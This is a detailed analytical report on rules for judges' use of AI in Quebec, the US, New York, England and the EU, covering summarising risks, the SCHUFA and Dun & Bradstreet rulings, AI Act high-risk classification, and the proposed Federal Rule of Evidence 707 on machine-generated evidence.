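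Reducing 400 pages to three requires deciding what is relevant, so descriptive selection cannot be separated from normative selection in summaries of long documents. The distinction is much clearer for a chronology, because the judge picks the facts and the model only puts them in order.

Deciding which precedents are relevant is normative selection, which belongs to the judge, but any research tool that ranks its results makes part of that selection for her. Suppose a search returns 40 cases, she reads the first five, and the controlling decision is twelfth. Her order will describe five real cases correctly and omit the controlling one. In the car accident experiment, a judge who never saw the two South Dakota decisions about shared home states could easily have thought the question was open. Older search engines also rank results, and the parties' lawyers usually supply what the judge misses,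 so the risk is greatest when one side has no lawyer.

Searching a closed source is safer, but the answers can still be incomplete. One tool in the pilot reproduced passages from the judges' internal guide to family law. On ten test questions, it quoted the guide word for word every time, but staff rated only 40% of its answers complete. Ten questions marked by the court's own staff can't establish an error rate.

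The courts recommend against using AI for **polishing reasons after the result is fixed**, although this looks like the most harmless of the three tasks. Small edits can change a ruling's legal effect. "I am not persuaded that the engineer inspected the attic" might become "The engineer did not inspect the attic", which turns a failure of proof into a finding of fact that an appeals court will probably leave alone. "In these circumstances, two months' notice was enough" might become "Two months' notice is enough", which lawyers for other builders will quote as a rule.

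But the judge can catch such changes by comparing the corrected text with the one she wrote. To catch an omission from a summary, she has to read the whole record, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Quebec's courts therefore allow summaries and advise against language correction, even though summaries pose the greater risk to the outcome. Confidentiality justifies keeping drafts out of commercial chatbots, but it is a much weaker objection to a secure tool. If the courts get one, they should let judges use it to correct the language of a finished draft, and they should tighten the rule on summaries.

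### Looser rules elsewhere

US federal judges have more freedom than judges in Quebec. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts says the interim guidance of July 2025 was meant to leave room for experiment. The guidance recommends extreme caution when AI helps with novel legal questions, and encourages each court to consider defining which tasks its approved tools may be used for. eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026) reports that four judges and a professor published an unofficial guide in August that starts from the existing rules of judicial conduct, while the national task force works on permanent guidance.

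New York relies mainly on controlling the tools. Its interim policy of October 2025 limits all judges and staff in the state court system to approved generative AI tools and requires them to complete training. According to the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), these tools can help with drafting documents and summarising data, but judges should never use them for decisions they are ethically obliged to make themselves. An appendix lists the permitted services and what each may be used for, according to a summary in the Universidad de los Andes' *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Another New York rule took effect in June 2026, but it covers lawyers.

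In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance of October 2025 treats summarising as a potentially useful task for AI, but advises against using AI for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify independently. Under the guidance, judges must also always read the underlying documents. This is a good safeguard against summaries that omit important details, though it loses much of the time a summary could save.

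| | Quebec | US federal courts | New York | England and Wales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Recommendations | Interim suggestions | Mandatory policy | Guidance |
| Deciding the case | No | Caution against delegating it | No | The judge's own responsibility |
| Drafting | Not the reasons or orders | Left to each court | Useful, with careful review | Legal analysis not recommended |
| Summarising | If strictly descriptive | Left to each court | Useful, with careful review | Useful, but read the documents |
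| Finding law | Only in a source the judge supplies | Extreme caution on novel questions | Approved tools only | Not for results the judge can't verify |

The European Union goes further than any of them by imposing binding legal duties on some AI systems that courts use.

### The case against strict lists

Delay also harms people, and a tenant waiting for an eviction ruling or a parent waiting for a custody ruling benefits from anything that safely shortens the wait. In the Superior Court's pilot, 16 of the 19 judges who answered the final survey agreed that the tools helped them do certain tasks more efficiently. Trial judges in Pakistan resolved more cases where more of them had trained on JudgeGPT. A strict list of permitted tasks can also reduce accuracy. Law students who used the Californian assistant for default judgments rejected more invalid claims of the most serious kind, but Quebec's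 guidelines advise judges against asking AI for that kind of legal check. The list also leaves out asking a model to criticise a draft judgment.

The courts reply that checking can cancel out the apparent time savings. They may be right about some tasks. The pilot can't settle this, because the court asked volunteers how much time they had saved but did not time them. The default judgment study timed its participants and found savings on a narrow task with quoted sources. It would make sense for Quebec to test such narrow tasks separately rather than group them with deciding who wins.

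The second objection is that nobody can enforce a list inside a judge's chambers. Of the 13 pilot judges who answered the main opening survey, 12 had already used AI, five of them occasionally and four regularly. During the pilot, six of 19 said they had used the tools for summarising, although staff had set the tools not to summarise long texts. Some of the six may have summarised only short ones. Another gap is that the guidelines are addressed to judges and do not mention clerks, although a clerk and an intern produced the AI errors in the two withdrawn American orders. In Canadian Lawyer's survey of Canadian courts, *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three courts said they had rules on how clerks may use AI.

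Still, judges follow many rules that no one polices. The ban on private conversations about a pending case is worth having even though nobody listens to judges' phone calls. A written rule guides the majority who want to behave properly, and gives a clerk grounds for refusing a shortcut. It would be more effective if breaking it had a known consequence.

AI built into ordinary software is the hardest problem for a task list. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) noted that generative AI was becoming a standard feature of many products and that some judges might be using it without realising. A judge might be typing a judgment in a word processor that starts offering rewrites after an update. If the feature sends her text to a language model, she has given a draft judgment to an AI tool without choosing to. She can't follow the list unless someone tells her what her software does. Quebec's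 courts say they may publish a separate inventory of tools. New York's approach is better for this problem, because technical staff can examine a product once for everybody and switch off features that judges shouldn't use.

New York's advisory committee has argued against both banning lawyers from using AI and requiring them to disclose its use. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026), the committee reasoned that a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies that nothing in it is fictitious. This argument applies poorly to judges, because a judge who signs a false order rarely faces the penalties a lawyer would.

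### Disclosure, and what a suspicious party can do

Quebec's judges do not have to tell the parties that they used AI. The optional self-test only has them consider whether disclosing a planned use would hurt public confidence. Under the English guidance, judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work, and US federal guidance leaves users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI and to whom. Litigants can face stricter rules. Quebec's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail, requires them to declare their use of AI under its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Activities*.

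Some judges voluntarily disclose that they used AI. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, said in a 2024 opinion that he had consulted it, as Torys' *Is AI judging me?* notes. In 2025 Christopher McNall, a tax judge in England, wrote that he had used AI to summarise the documents in a procedural dispute. He explained that he had decided the dispute on paper, that no witness's honesty was at issue and that the decision was his own. A losing party can act on a statement like McNall's because it identifies the task AI was used for.

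A judge's duty to disclose AI use should depend on what the AI contributed. If it raised a new fact or legal point, she should put that to both sides, as she should when an AI critic raises one. If she relied on an AI summary instead of reading the evidence, she should say so. She need not disclose that AI corrected a comma. So much software now contains AI that a duty to disclose every use would soon put the same sentence at the end of every judgment.

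Without disclosure, a party who suspects AI has to look for traces in the judgment. In the arbitration case, false citations were enough. The arbitrator had dismissed a care provider's claim for about $1.2 million because it came too late. His own reasoning rested on one article that nobody could find and four decisions that did not exist. The provider's opponent argued that the court needed expert evidence to conclude that he had used AI. Sheehan disagreed, because he needed only to find AI use more likely than not, and the reference numbers of the three supposed court decisions among the four led to unrelated cases. He found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

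That inference goes a little too far. Invented authorities prove that somebody didn't check them, but the arbitrator could have reached his own decision first and then asked a model for support. Sheehan's safer finding was that the fake decisions were central to the reasoning, so a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. The annulment therefore did not depend on the result being wrong. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a comparable notice requirement. Sheehan added that minor uses of AI might not justify annulment, and that a decision might stand on an ordinary appeal if it contained no error.

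That last remark matters to anyone appealing a judge's ruling. The appellant should attack the false citation or unsupported finding as an error in its own right, which does not require proving who or what wrote it. Robert Diab, a law professor whom Charbonneau quotes, asks more broadly whether a judge's reliance on AI makes a trial unfair in itself. The $120 million appeal may give Quebec's Court of Appeal a chance to decide that question.

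Other routes are limited. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 1989 that nobody can compel a judge to explain how she reached a decision. Complaints about judges of the Court of Québec and the municipal courts go to the province's judicial council, the Conseil de la magistrature du Québec, which deals with conduct. In an unrelated case in June, the council dismissed questions about how a judge had interpreted the evidence because they fell outside its role (*Décision à la suite de l'examen d'une plainte*, 2026). A complaint about AI would have to concern something like a breach of confidentiality or a failure to check sources.

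All of these routes depend on the judge's carelessness. If she let a model choose the winner and then verified every citation, the parties would have nothing to find. The self-test suggests that judges write their own analysis before they consult the tool and keep a record of it. The courts could require this, and allow a chief justice to inspect the record in private when a party has good grounds for suspicion.

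## European Union law: when a score counts as the decision

Quebec's courts rely on each judge to notice when help from AI turns into influence. In the European Union, whether using a score was lawful can depend on how much it influenced the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over automated decisions about them. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, but its main rules for courts do not apply until December 2027.

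### The SCHUFA ruling

The leading case on scores is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, after the private German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, assuming that she will behave like other people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete the data she believed was wrong.

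SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to act against the company, so OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied to the score.

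Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that contains safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

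SCHUFA's defence was that it only produced a number. The court rejected this in three steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated.
3. The score had a significant effect, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court's best argument was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how the score worked. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to Wiesbaden, where the judges had to decide whether German law validly authorises this kind of scoring.

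### Proving that a lender "draws strongly" on a score

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. The same score could count as a decision if the bank receiving it follows it, but only as information if the bank makes its own enquiries. SCHUFA's duties thus depend partly on what its customers do with the score, which SCHUFA may not know.

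The court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". It described a score that plays "a determining role" and leads to refusal "in almost all cases", but a high refusal rate can overstate the score's influence. Suppose 200 loan applicants have low scores and the bank refuses 196 of them, or 98%. If 170 of the 200 also have unpaid debts or too little income, the bank would have refused those people anyway. The other 30 had nothing against them except the score, and the bank refused 26 of them, so the score evidently decided their applications. If the bank had refused only four of them, the overall refusal rate would still have been 87%, but the score would have made little difference.

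The Dane County trial shows the same problem with real data, since bail decisions usually matched the algorithm's recommendation even when the commissioner hadn't seen it.

Better evidence would come from the lender's files. A written instruction to refuse anyone below a certain score would nearly settle the matter, and a log showing that staff spend twenty seconds on each low-scoring application might do the same. An investigator could test loan officers with pairs of files identical except for the score. OQ could not have gathered this evidence herself, because all she had was one refusal. But the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, so a regulator or court can reasonably expect the lender and the agency to produce the records.

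This is better than taking the judge's word, as in *Loomis*, because it looks at many decisions. But its weakness will grow as AI improves, because a careful judge with a very accurate tool will look much like one who never checks.

The GDPR covers courts as well as banks, but data protection authorities are not allowed to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. A litigant would therefore normally have to raise Article 22 with the court itself. Sentencing scores fall under a separate directive on criminal justice, which contains a similar ban.

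### How much explanation a person can demand

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice considered what someone like OQ is entitled to know. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her, however, indicated that her credit was very good.

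The Austrian courts ordered a proper explanation, and the dispute moved on to what that would have to include. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to hand over CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the cut-off points between values. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the answer. (The company had been arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.)

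The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the company could tell her that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her current address for three years instead of one.

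With an explanation of that kind, CK knows what to contest if the company has her address history wrong. She still can't tell whether it is reasonable to give an address so much weight, and she can't verify the explanation by herself. To address the problem of verification, the court required a company that claims trade secrecy to show the protected information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that Austria could not keep a law that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In *Loomis*, by contrast, neither the defendant nor the judges saw the weights.

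The "actually applied" standard would be hard to meet with a language model, because the model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Changing one fact in the file and rerunning the model several times would be a more reliable basis for an explanation.

### Which court tools the AI Act covers

Whether Article 22 applies depends on what people do with a score. The AI Act is more like product safety law, because it classifies a system by the use its provider (usually its developer) intends. Its Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, which are lawful but subject to extra duties. One entry covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A tool that predicts reoffending comes under a different entry, on law enforcement.

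The entry for courts also covers alternative dispute resolution, in which an impartial body settles disputes outside court. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, limits this to procedures whose outcome has legal effects for at least one side. That normally includes arbitration but not mediation that ends in a voluntary agreement. A court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, so a tool built for such experts can be high-risk. The entry does not cover tools for the parties' own lawyers and experts.

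A provider can escape the high-risk category if its system only:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improves the result of work a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating documents

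None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, that is, uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

These are some of the Commission's examples of tools for judges:

| Tool | High-risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Drafts the reasons or the decision | Yes |
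| Analyses the facts and suggests which precedents apply | Yes |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | No |
| Transcribes hearings | No |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | No, if it draws no conclusions |
| Corrects the style of a judgment the judge has drafted | No, exempt |
| Lists factual points that a draft judgment seems to miss | No, exempt if it suggests no answers |

The Commission acknowledges in a companion document, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Its list is still more sensible than Quebec's in one respect, because it treats polishing a draft judgment as low-risk. The last row also gives developers a reason to build tools that criticise a judge's draft instead of writing it.

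Recital 61, in the preamble, states that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. The binding rules on human control are in the articles and are less absolute.

### What suppliers and courts must do, and from when

The provider of a high-risk system must test it, state its accuracy in the instructions, keep technical documentation and make the system log its own operation. The provider must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to stay aware of what the article calls "automation bias", the possible tendency to rely on the system too much, especially when it makes recommendations.

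The court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs, assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It covers every category in Annex III except critical infrastructure, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI. This right is broader than CK's because it applies to decisions based on the system's output, even if they are not fully automated. A litigant could use it even if the judge had thought hard about the case, but the litigant would have to know that the judge had used the system.

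Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The European Parliament and Council agreed in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, saying that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III systems, including those for courts, now apply from 2 December 2027.

A system already on the market by that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private arbitration body is not normally a public authority, so it could apparently keep using an old, unchanged tool indefinitely.

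Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because it is outside the part of the Act that lawmakers postponed. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the provisions that make a system high-risk don't apply yet. A litigant who relied on it today would probably fail.

The same regulation softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. From 2027, a court will still have to assign trained people to oversee its high-risk systems.

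### A tool that ranks asylum appeals

Suppose a court has 1,000 asylum appeals waiting. It buys software, trained on past rulings, that ranks the appeals by their predicted chance of success. The software sends the 300 lowest-ranked appeals to single judges, who decide them from the written file alone, and the other appellants get a hearing.

Under the GDPR, whether the ranking counts as a "decision" about who wins depends on how strongly the judges draw on it. The court could test this by hiding the ranking from the judges in a random half of the 300 low-ranked cases. Suppose they reject 146 of 150 appeals when they see the ranking and 135 of 150 when they don't. An appellant's lawyer would point out that the judges agreed with a low ranking 97% of the time, which sounds like SCHUFA. The court would reply that they rejected 90% of such appeals without seeing it. Both figures are correct,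 but about 11 more people lost their appeals because of the ranking. Nobody knows whether the Court of Justice would say the judges drew strongly on it.

The loss of a hearing is an easier case because the software alone determines who gets one, and a chance to speak to the judge can matter greatly to an asylum seeker whose credibility is in doubt. That selection is very likely an automated decision even if the judges later ignore the ranking.

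Article 22 would then prohibit the ranking unless an exception applied. The court has no contract with the appellants, and their consent would mean little, since they can't take their appeals elsewhere. The only remaining exception is a law that authorises the ranking and contains safeguards, so the court could not introduce the tool on its own initiative. Because asylum files reveal people's religion, politics and health, the law would also have to serve a substantial public interest.

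If such a law existed, an appellant could ask for the kind of explanation CK was owed. She might learn that her appeal would have ranked in the top half if she had come from a different country. She can't change her nationality, but her lawyer could use this explanation to argue that the tool discriminates.

The AI Act classifies the tool as high-risk however much the judges rely on its ranking. The tool analyses the facts of each appeal and predicts how the law will apply to them, so it falls within the entry for courts. A similar tool for the officials who decide asylum applications would come under the entry on migration. None of the exemptions applies. The European Commission does not regard scoring or ranking cases as a narrow procedural task, or a specific evaluation of a case as preparatory, and the tool almost certainly profiles the appellants. Adding a human reviewer would not change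 the classification.

The provider would then have to state how accurate the tool is. The obvious measure, agreement with the judges' rulings, is a poor one because it rises when judges follow the tool's ranking. On low-ranked appeals, the tool scores 90% when the judges can't see the ranking and 97% when they can. Training the next version on rulings by judges who saw the ranking would build the same effect into the model. A court should therefore insist on accuracy figures from cases that judges decided without seeing the ranking.

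If the court started using the tool today, the GDPR would apply immediately. The AI Act's duties might not apply until August 2030 if the tool's design stayed much the same. The court could avoid most of these problems by sorting appeals by filing date or by whether the appellant is in detention.

### Are the exemptions too wide?

Critics of the exemptions object that the company with the most to gain decides whether its own product is exempt. The Commission has tried to limit this risk by reading the exemptions narrowly. A provider can't gain an exemption by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output influences decisions. National authorities can also ask to see the provider's reasoning. These safeguards answer the objection well for tools that rank cases or draft rulings.

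The Commission's position is less convincing for tools that select information. Its asylum examples treat neutral summaries of interviews as preparatory, although these can omit a decisive remark, as can the descriptive summaries that Quebec allows. The chronology tool raises the same difficulty, since someone or something has to choose which events to include. The Commission says that a tool which picks out the key arguments from a court transcript might be high-risk, but it is hard to distinguish that from a neutral summary.

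General chatbots are a bigger gap, because a system is high-risk only if its provider intends it for a listed use, and most chatbots are not made for judges. An EU judge who asked one to research a pending case, as the intern in New Jersey did, would probably be using a system outside the high-risk rules. A court that officially adopted a chatbot for legal research might take on the provider's duties by giving the system a new purpose, but one judge with a private account probably would not. The Commission reviewed Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, in May 2026 and found no immediate changes necessary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Widening the list would not close this gap, because a chatbot's status would still depend on what its provider intends. Courts need their own rules on which tools judges may use, as New York has.

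### Can a signature satisfy the law?

The other main criticism is that a person who approves whatever the machine produces can satisfy both laws. Under the GDPR, the worry comes from the word "solely", because it is unclear whether a decision is still solely automated if a clerk clicks "approve". Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that lawyers had long seen the word as a problem.

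SCHUFA largely answers this. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering banks whose staff took part in the decision but followed the score almost every time. European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that a token gesture doesn't count. But in SCHUFA one company produced the score and another used it, and the judges worried about a gap between the two. A court that runs its own tool could argue that no such gap exists, because its judge makes the only decision and can explain it. That argument should fail if the judge follows the tool in nearly every case without reading the file, although the Court of Justice has not yet said so.

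A test based on agreement is also easy to evade. A bank could tell its staff to overrule one low score in ten, more or less at random, and cite the overrides as proof of human judgment, though applicants would be no better off. A regulator would have to check whether the overrides were sensible as well as count them.

The AI Act has the opposite weakness. It requires oversight however often the overseer agrees with the system, but it mostly addresses what overseers are able to do. A court can appoint a trained judge, give her the power to override the system and warn her about automation bias, and she may still miss most of its errors, as people in the experiments on AI advice often did. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that she must catch.

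The Act's defenders can fairly reply that no law can make a judge pay attention, and that the Act at least secures the conditions for real review, including logs that would make it possible to identify a judge who never disagrees with the AI. A court could also test its overseers with planted errors, as it could test an AI critic. The Act does not require such a test, and courts would have to run it themselves because supervisors, who may not interfere with judges' work on cases, could not easily impose one.

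## A proposed US rule for AI conclusions offered as evidence

The AI Act regulates tools that courts use in their own work. AI output also reaches courts when one side offers it as evidence. The judge must then rule on its admissibility, that is, whether the jury may consider it. US federal judges have a reliability test for the opinions of human experts. Since 2023, a committee of judges and lawyers has been considering how to apply that test to AI conclusions that no expert presents, but the project has stalled.

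### How judges screen an expert's opinion

Suppose a painter sues a poster company for copying her seascape, and an art historian is ready to testify that the poster is a copy. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the historian must be qualified, and the painter must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the historian's specialised knowledge will help the jury
- she had enough facts or data, for example because she examined the painting itself
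- her principles and methods are reliable
- she applied them reliably to these two works

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that a judge assessing a method could ask whether anyone has tested it, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. If the judge lets the historian testify, the company's lawyer can still cross-examine her in front of the jury.

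If the historian relies on software that scores the similarity of images, she has to defend the software too. But instead of calling a historian, the painter could have an assistant in her lawyer's office upload the two images and tell the jury that they scored 87 out of 100. The assistant offers no opinion of her own, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. The painter could even do without the assistant's testimony, because Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate a machine's record with a written certificate.

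This gap worried the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), gives a similar example of a program that compares artworks, and another in which a witness who merely "pressed the button" presents a facial recognition result.

The authentication rules don't close the gap, because the certificate shows only that the program produced the score, not that the score means anything. If unrelated seascapes often get more than 80 points, a score of 87 is almost no evidence of copying. Authentication also requires much less proof, only enough for a reasonable jury to accept that the item is what the party claims. One authentication rule, 901(b)(9), does refer to a process that produces an accurate result. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal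 Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a memo for the committee warned that repealing it could have unintended consequences for simpler machine records.

Cross-examination can't fill the gap either. The company's lawyer can ask the assistant which files she uploaded and whether she cropped them, but she doesn't know how often the program is wrong about seascapes. He can't question the program under oath, and even if it were a chatbot that could answer him, its explanation might have little to do with what produced the score. The ban on hearsay, which keeps out many second-hand statements, applies to what people say outside court and probably not to a program's output.

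### From the 2025 text to the 2026 redraft

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 instead of amending Rule 702, which it had just revised in 2023 partly because many courts had been leaving reliability questions to juries. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee approved the rule for publication by eight votes to one, with the Department of Justice voting against it. The Judicial Conference's *Memorandum to the Bench, Bar, and Public* invited comments until 16 February 2026.

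The published text applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a witness would count as expert testimony. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

For its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee had three redrafts from its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra. They differed mainly on whether a party needs an expert. The strictest required one at trial, where the other side could cross-examine the expert. Another required one only earlier, to prove reliability to the judge. Members preferred a five-clause compromise that normally requires an expert at that earlier stage but allows exceptions.

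Clause (a) covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness. A phone's record of when a call began would not be covered, since a witness needs no expertise to report a time. The party offering the evidence must prove that it meets the four requirements, which the redraft spells out instead of referring to Rule 702. Under the committee's draft note, the requirement of enough facts or data includes suitable training data. A judge should consider whether the data represents the kind of people involved in the case.

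**Clause (b)** normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has worked on the rule with the committee from the beginning, assumed that the expert could sometimes give a written statement instead of testifying.

The draft note is less clear about systems that nobody can explain. It recommends that judges exclude their output in most cases, but allows a party to get it admitted with an expert who describes the system's training and studies that show a low error rate. The second approach is better because researchers can count a large neural network's mistakes in recognising faces, even though nobody can explain in detail how it recognises them. A judge should give more weight to a measured error rate than to a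 plausible explanation of a system that nobody has tested.

**Clause (c)** requires reasonable notice, so the other side has a fair chance to respond. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that he will need an expert.

**Clause (d)** exempts facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody can reasonably dispute them. Courts already accept distances from Google Maps this way. Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Department of Justice, objected that judges would differ about which technologies qualify. Roth agreed that the rule would be uncertain for a time but expected courts to converge.

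**Clause (e)** takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute. It covers machine-based systems that pursue goals set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. This definition is broad enough to include both a language model and the weighted sum behind a COMPAS score. Its breadth does little harm where a conclusion needs no expertise, because clause (a) excludes such conclusions. But a lawyer could still argue that the definition doesn't cover a conventional program that estimates a car's speed from skid marks, because the program makes a calculation and not a "prediction". Jurors would find that estimate just as hard to assess as an AI's conclusion.

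The rule would apply mainly at trial. The Federal Rules of Evidence don't govern sentencing or bail hearings, so Rule 707 would not help a federal defendant challenge a risk score there.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

In a hypothetical robbery case, a police technician uploads a still from a shop's camera to a facial recognition program, which compares it with 2 million driving-licence photos and returns the defendant's photo with a score of 0.94. She has run hundreds of searches but doesn't know how the program works. The prosecutor wants her to tell the jury that the program found a match.

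The redraft would apply. The program makes a prediction, no expert presents it, and a human examiner who testified that the two photos show the same man would have to satisfy Rule 702. The prosecutor would need evidence like this:

| Requirement | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps the jury | How often a match at 0.94 is right in searches like this one | The score alone, which jurors may read as a 94% probability |
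| Enough facts or data | A sharp enough still, and training photos that include people like the defendant | The number of training photos |
| Reliable methods | Independent tests on stills from similar cameras | The company's tests on passport photos |
| Reliable application | The version, the threshold for a match, any editing of the still and the full list of candidates | The technician's assurance that she followed the usual steps |

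Error rates are easy to misuse. Suppose independent tests found one false match per million comparisons. The program made 2 million comparisons, so on average it will match about two innocent people, whether or not the robber's photo is in the collection. A juror might wrongly conclude from the error rate that the chance of having the wrong man is one in a million. The match would be a poor basis for a conviction on its own, but it could still be valuable alongside other evidence, such as the defendant's fingerprint on the till. The judge should ask how often searches of a collection this size go wrong, as well as how often single comparisons do.

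The number of tests matters too. A program that returns a wrong match in 3% of searches has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 100 test searches (0.97¹⁰⁰). Finding no mistakes in 100 tests is therefore weak evidence that the true error rate is much below 3%.

An average error rate can also hide a high rate for people like the defendant. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, found that some algorithms wrongly matched photos of Black and Asian people 10 to 100 times as often as photos of white people. Algorithms have changed since then, which is another reason to require tests of the version the police used. The tests should also use the same threshold as the police did, because a lower threshold finds more true matches but also produces more false ones.

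Under the draft note, the judge would also consider what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the result, and whether the defence and independent evaluators can access the system. A defendant would have far more ways to challenge the system's conclusion than Loomis had.

The jury might hear much less than the judge. Under the redraft, a prosecutor could prove reliability with an expert before trial, then call only the technician to testify about the match. The committee admits that AI output may then be harder to attack than a human expert's opinion, and suggests instructing the jury that machines make mistakes. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group representing companies and defence lawyers, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether anyone can properly test the evidence at trial without an expert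 to cross-examine.

Like the cautions in *Loomis*, a general warning doesn't help jurors judge how much to discount this match. The defence could call its own expert, but then the defendant has to pay to expose weaknesses in the prosecution's evidence. The stricter redraft, which puts an expert on the witness stand, would be better in criminal cases. The compromise makes more sense in a small civil dispute, where the cost of an expert could keep a well-tested program's output out of evidence.

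### The arguments over Rule 707

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the published rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* gives the basic argument for the rule, that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

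The Department of Justice thought the rule unnecessary because, Proskauer reports, it believed that Rule 702 already covers such evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. Shapiro added that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. One witness's testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) supported the department's view that the need was speculative. He had found no case in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert.

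That is a fair reason to doubt that the problem is widespread, but not a conclusive one. Courts rarely write opinions about evidence that nobody challenges, so a search of court decisions will usually miss it. Facial recognition and many tools that analyse phone data are not generative AI. Judges may choose not to use their power under Rule 611, and appeals courts seldom overturn that choice. The department's prosecutors offer much of the evidence that the proposed rule would restrict, so the department has an interest in keeping the current rules, just as defence lawyers have an interest in changing them.

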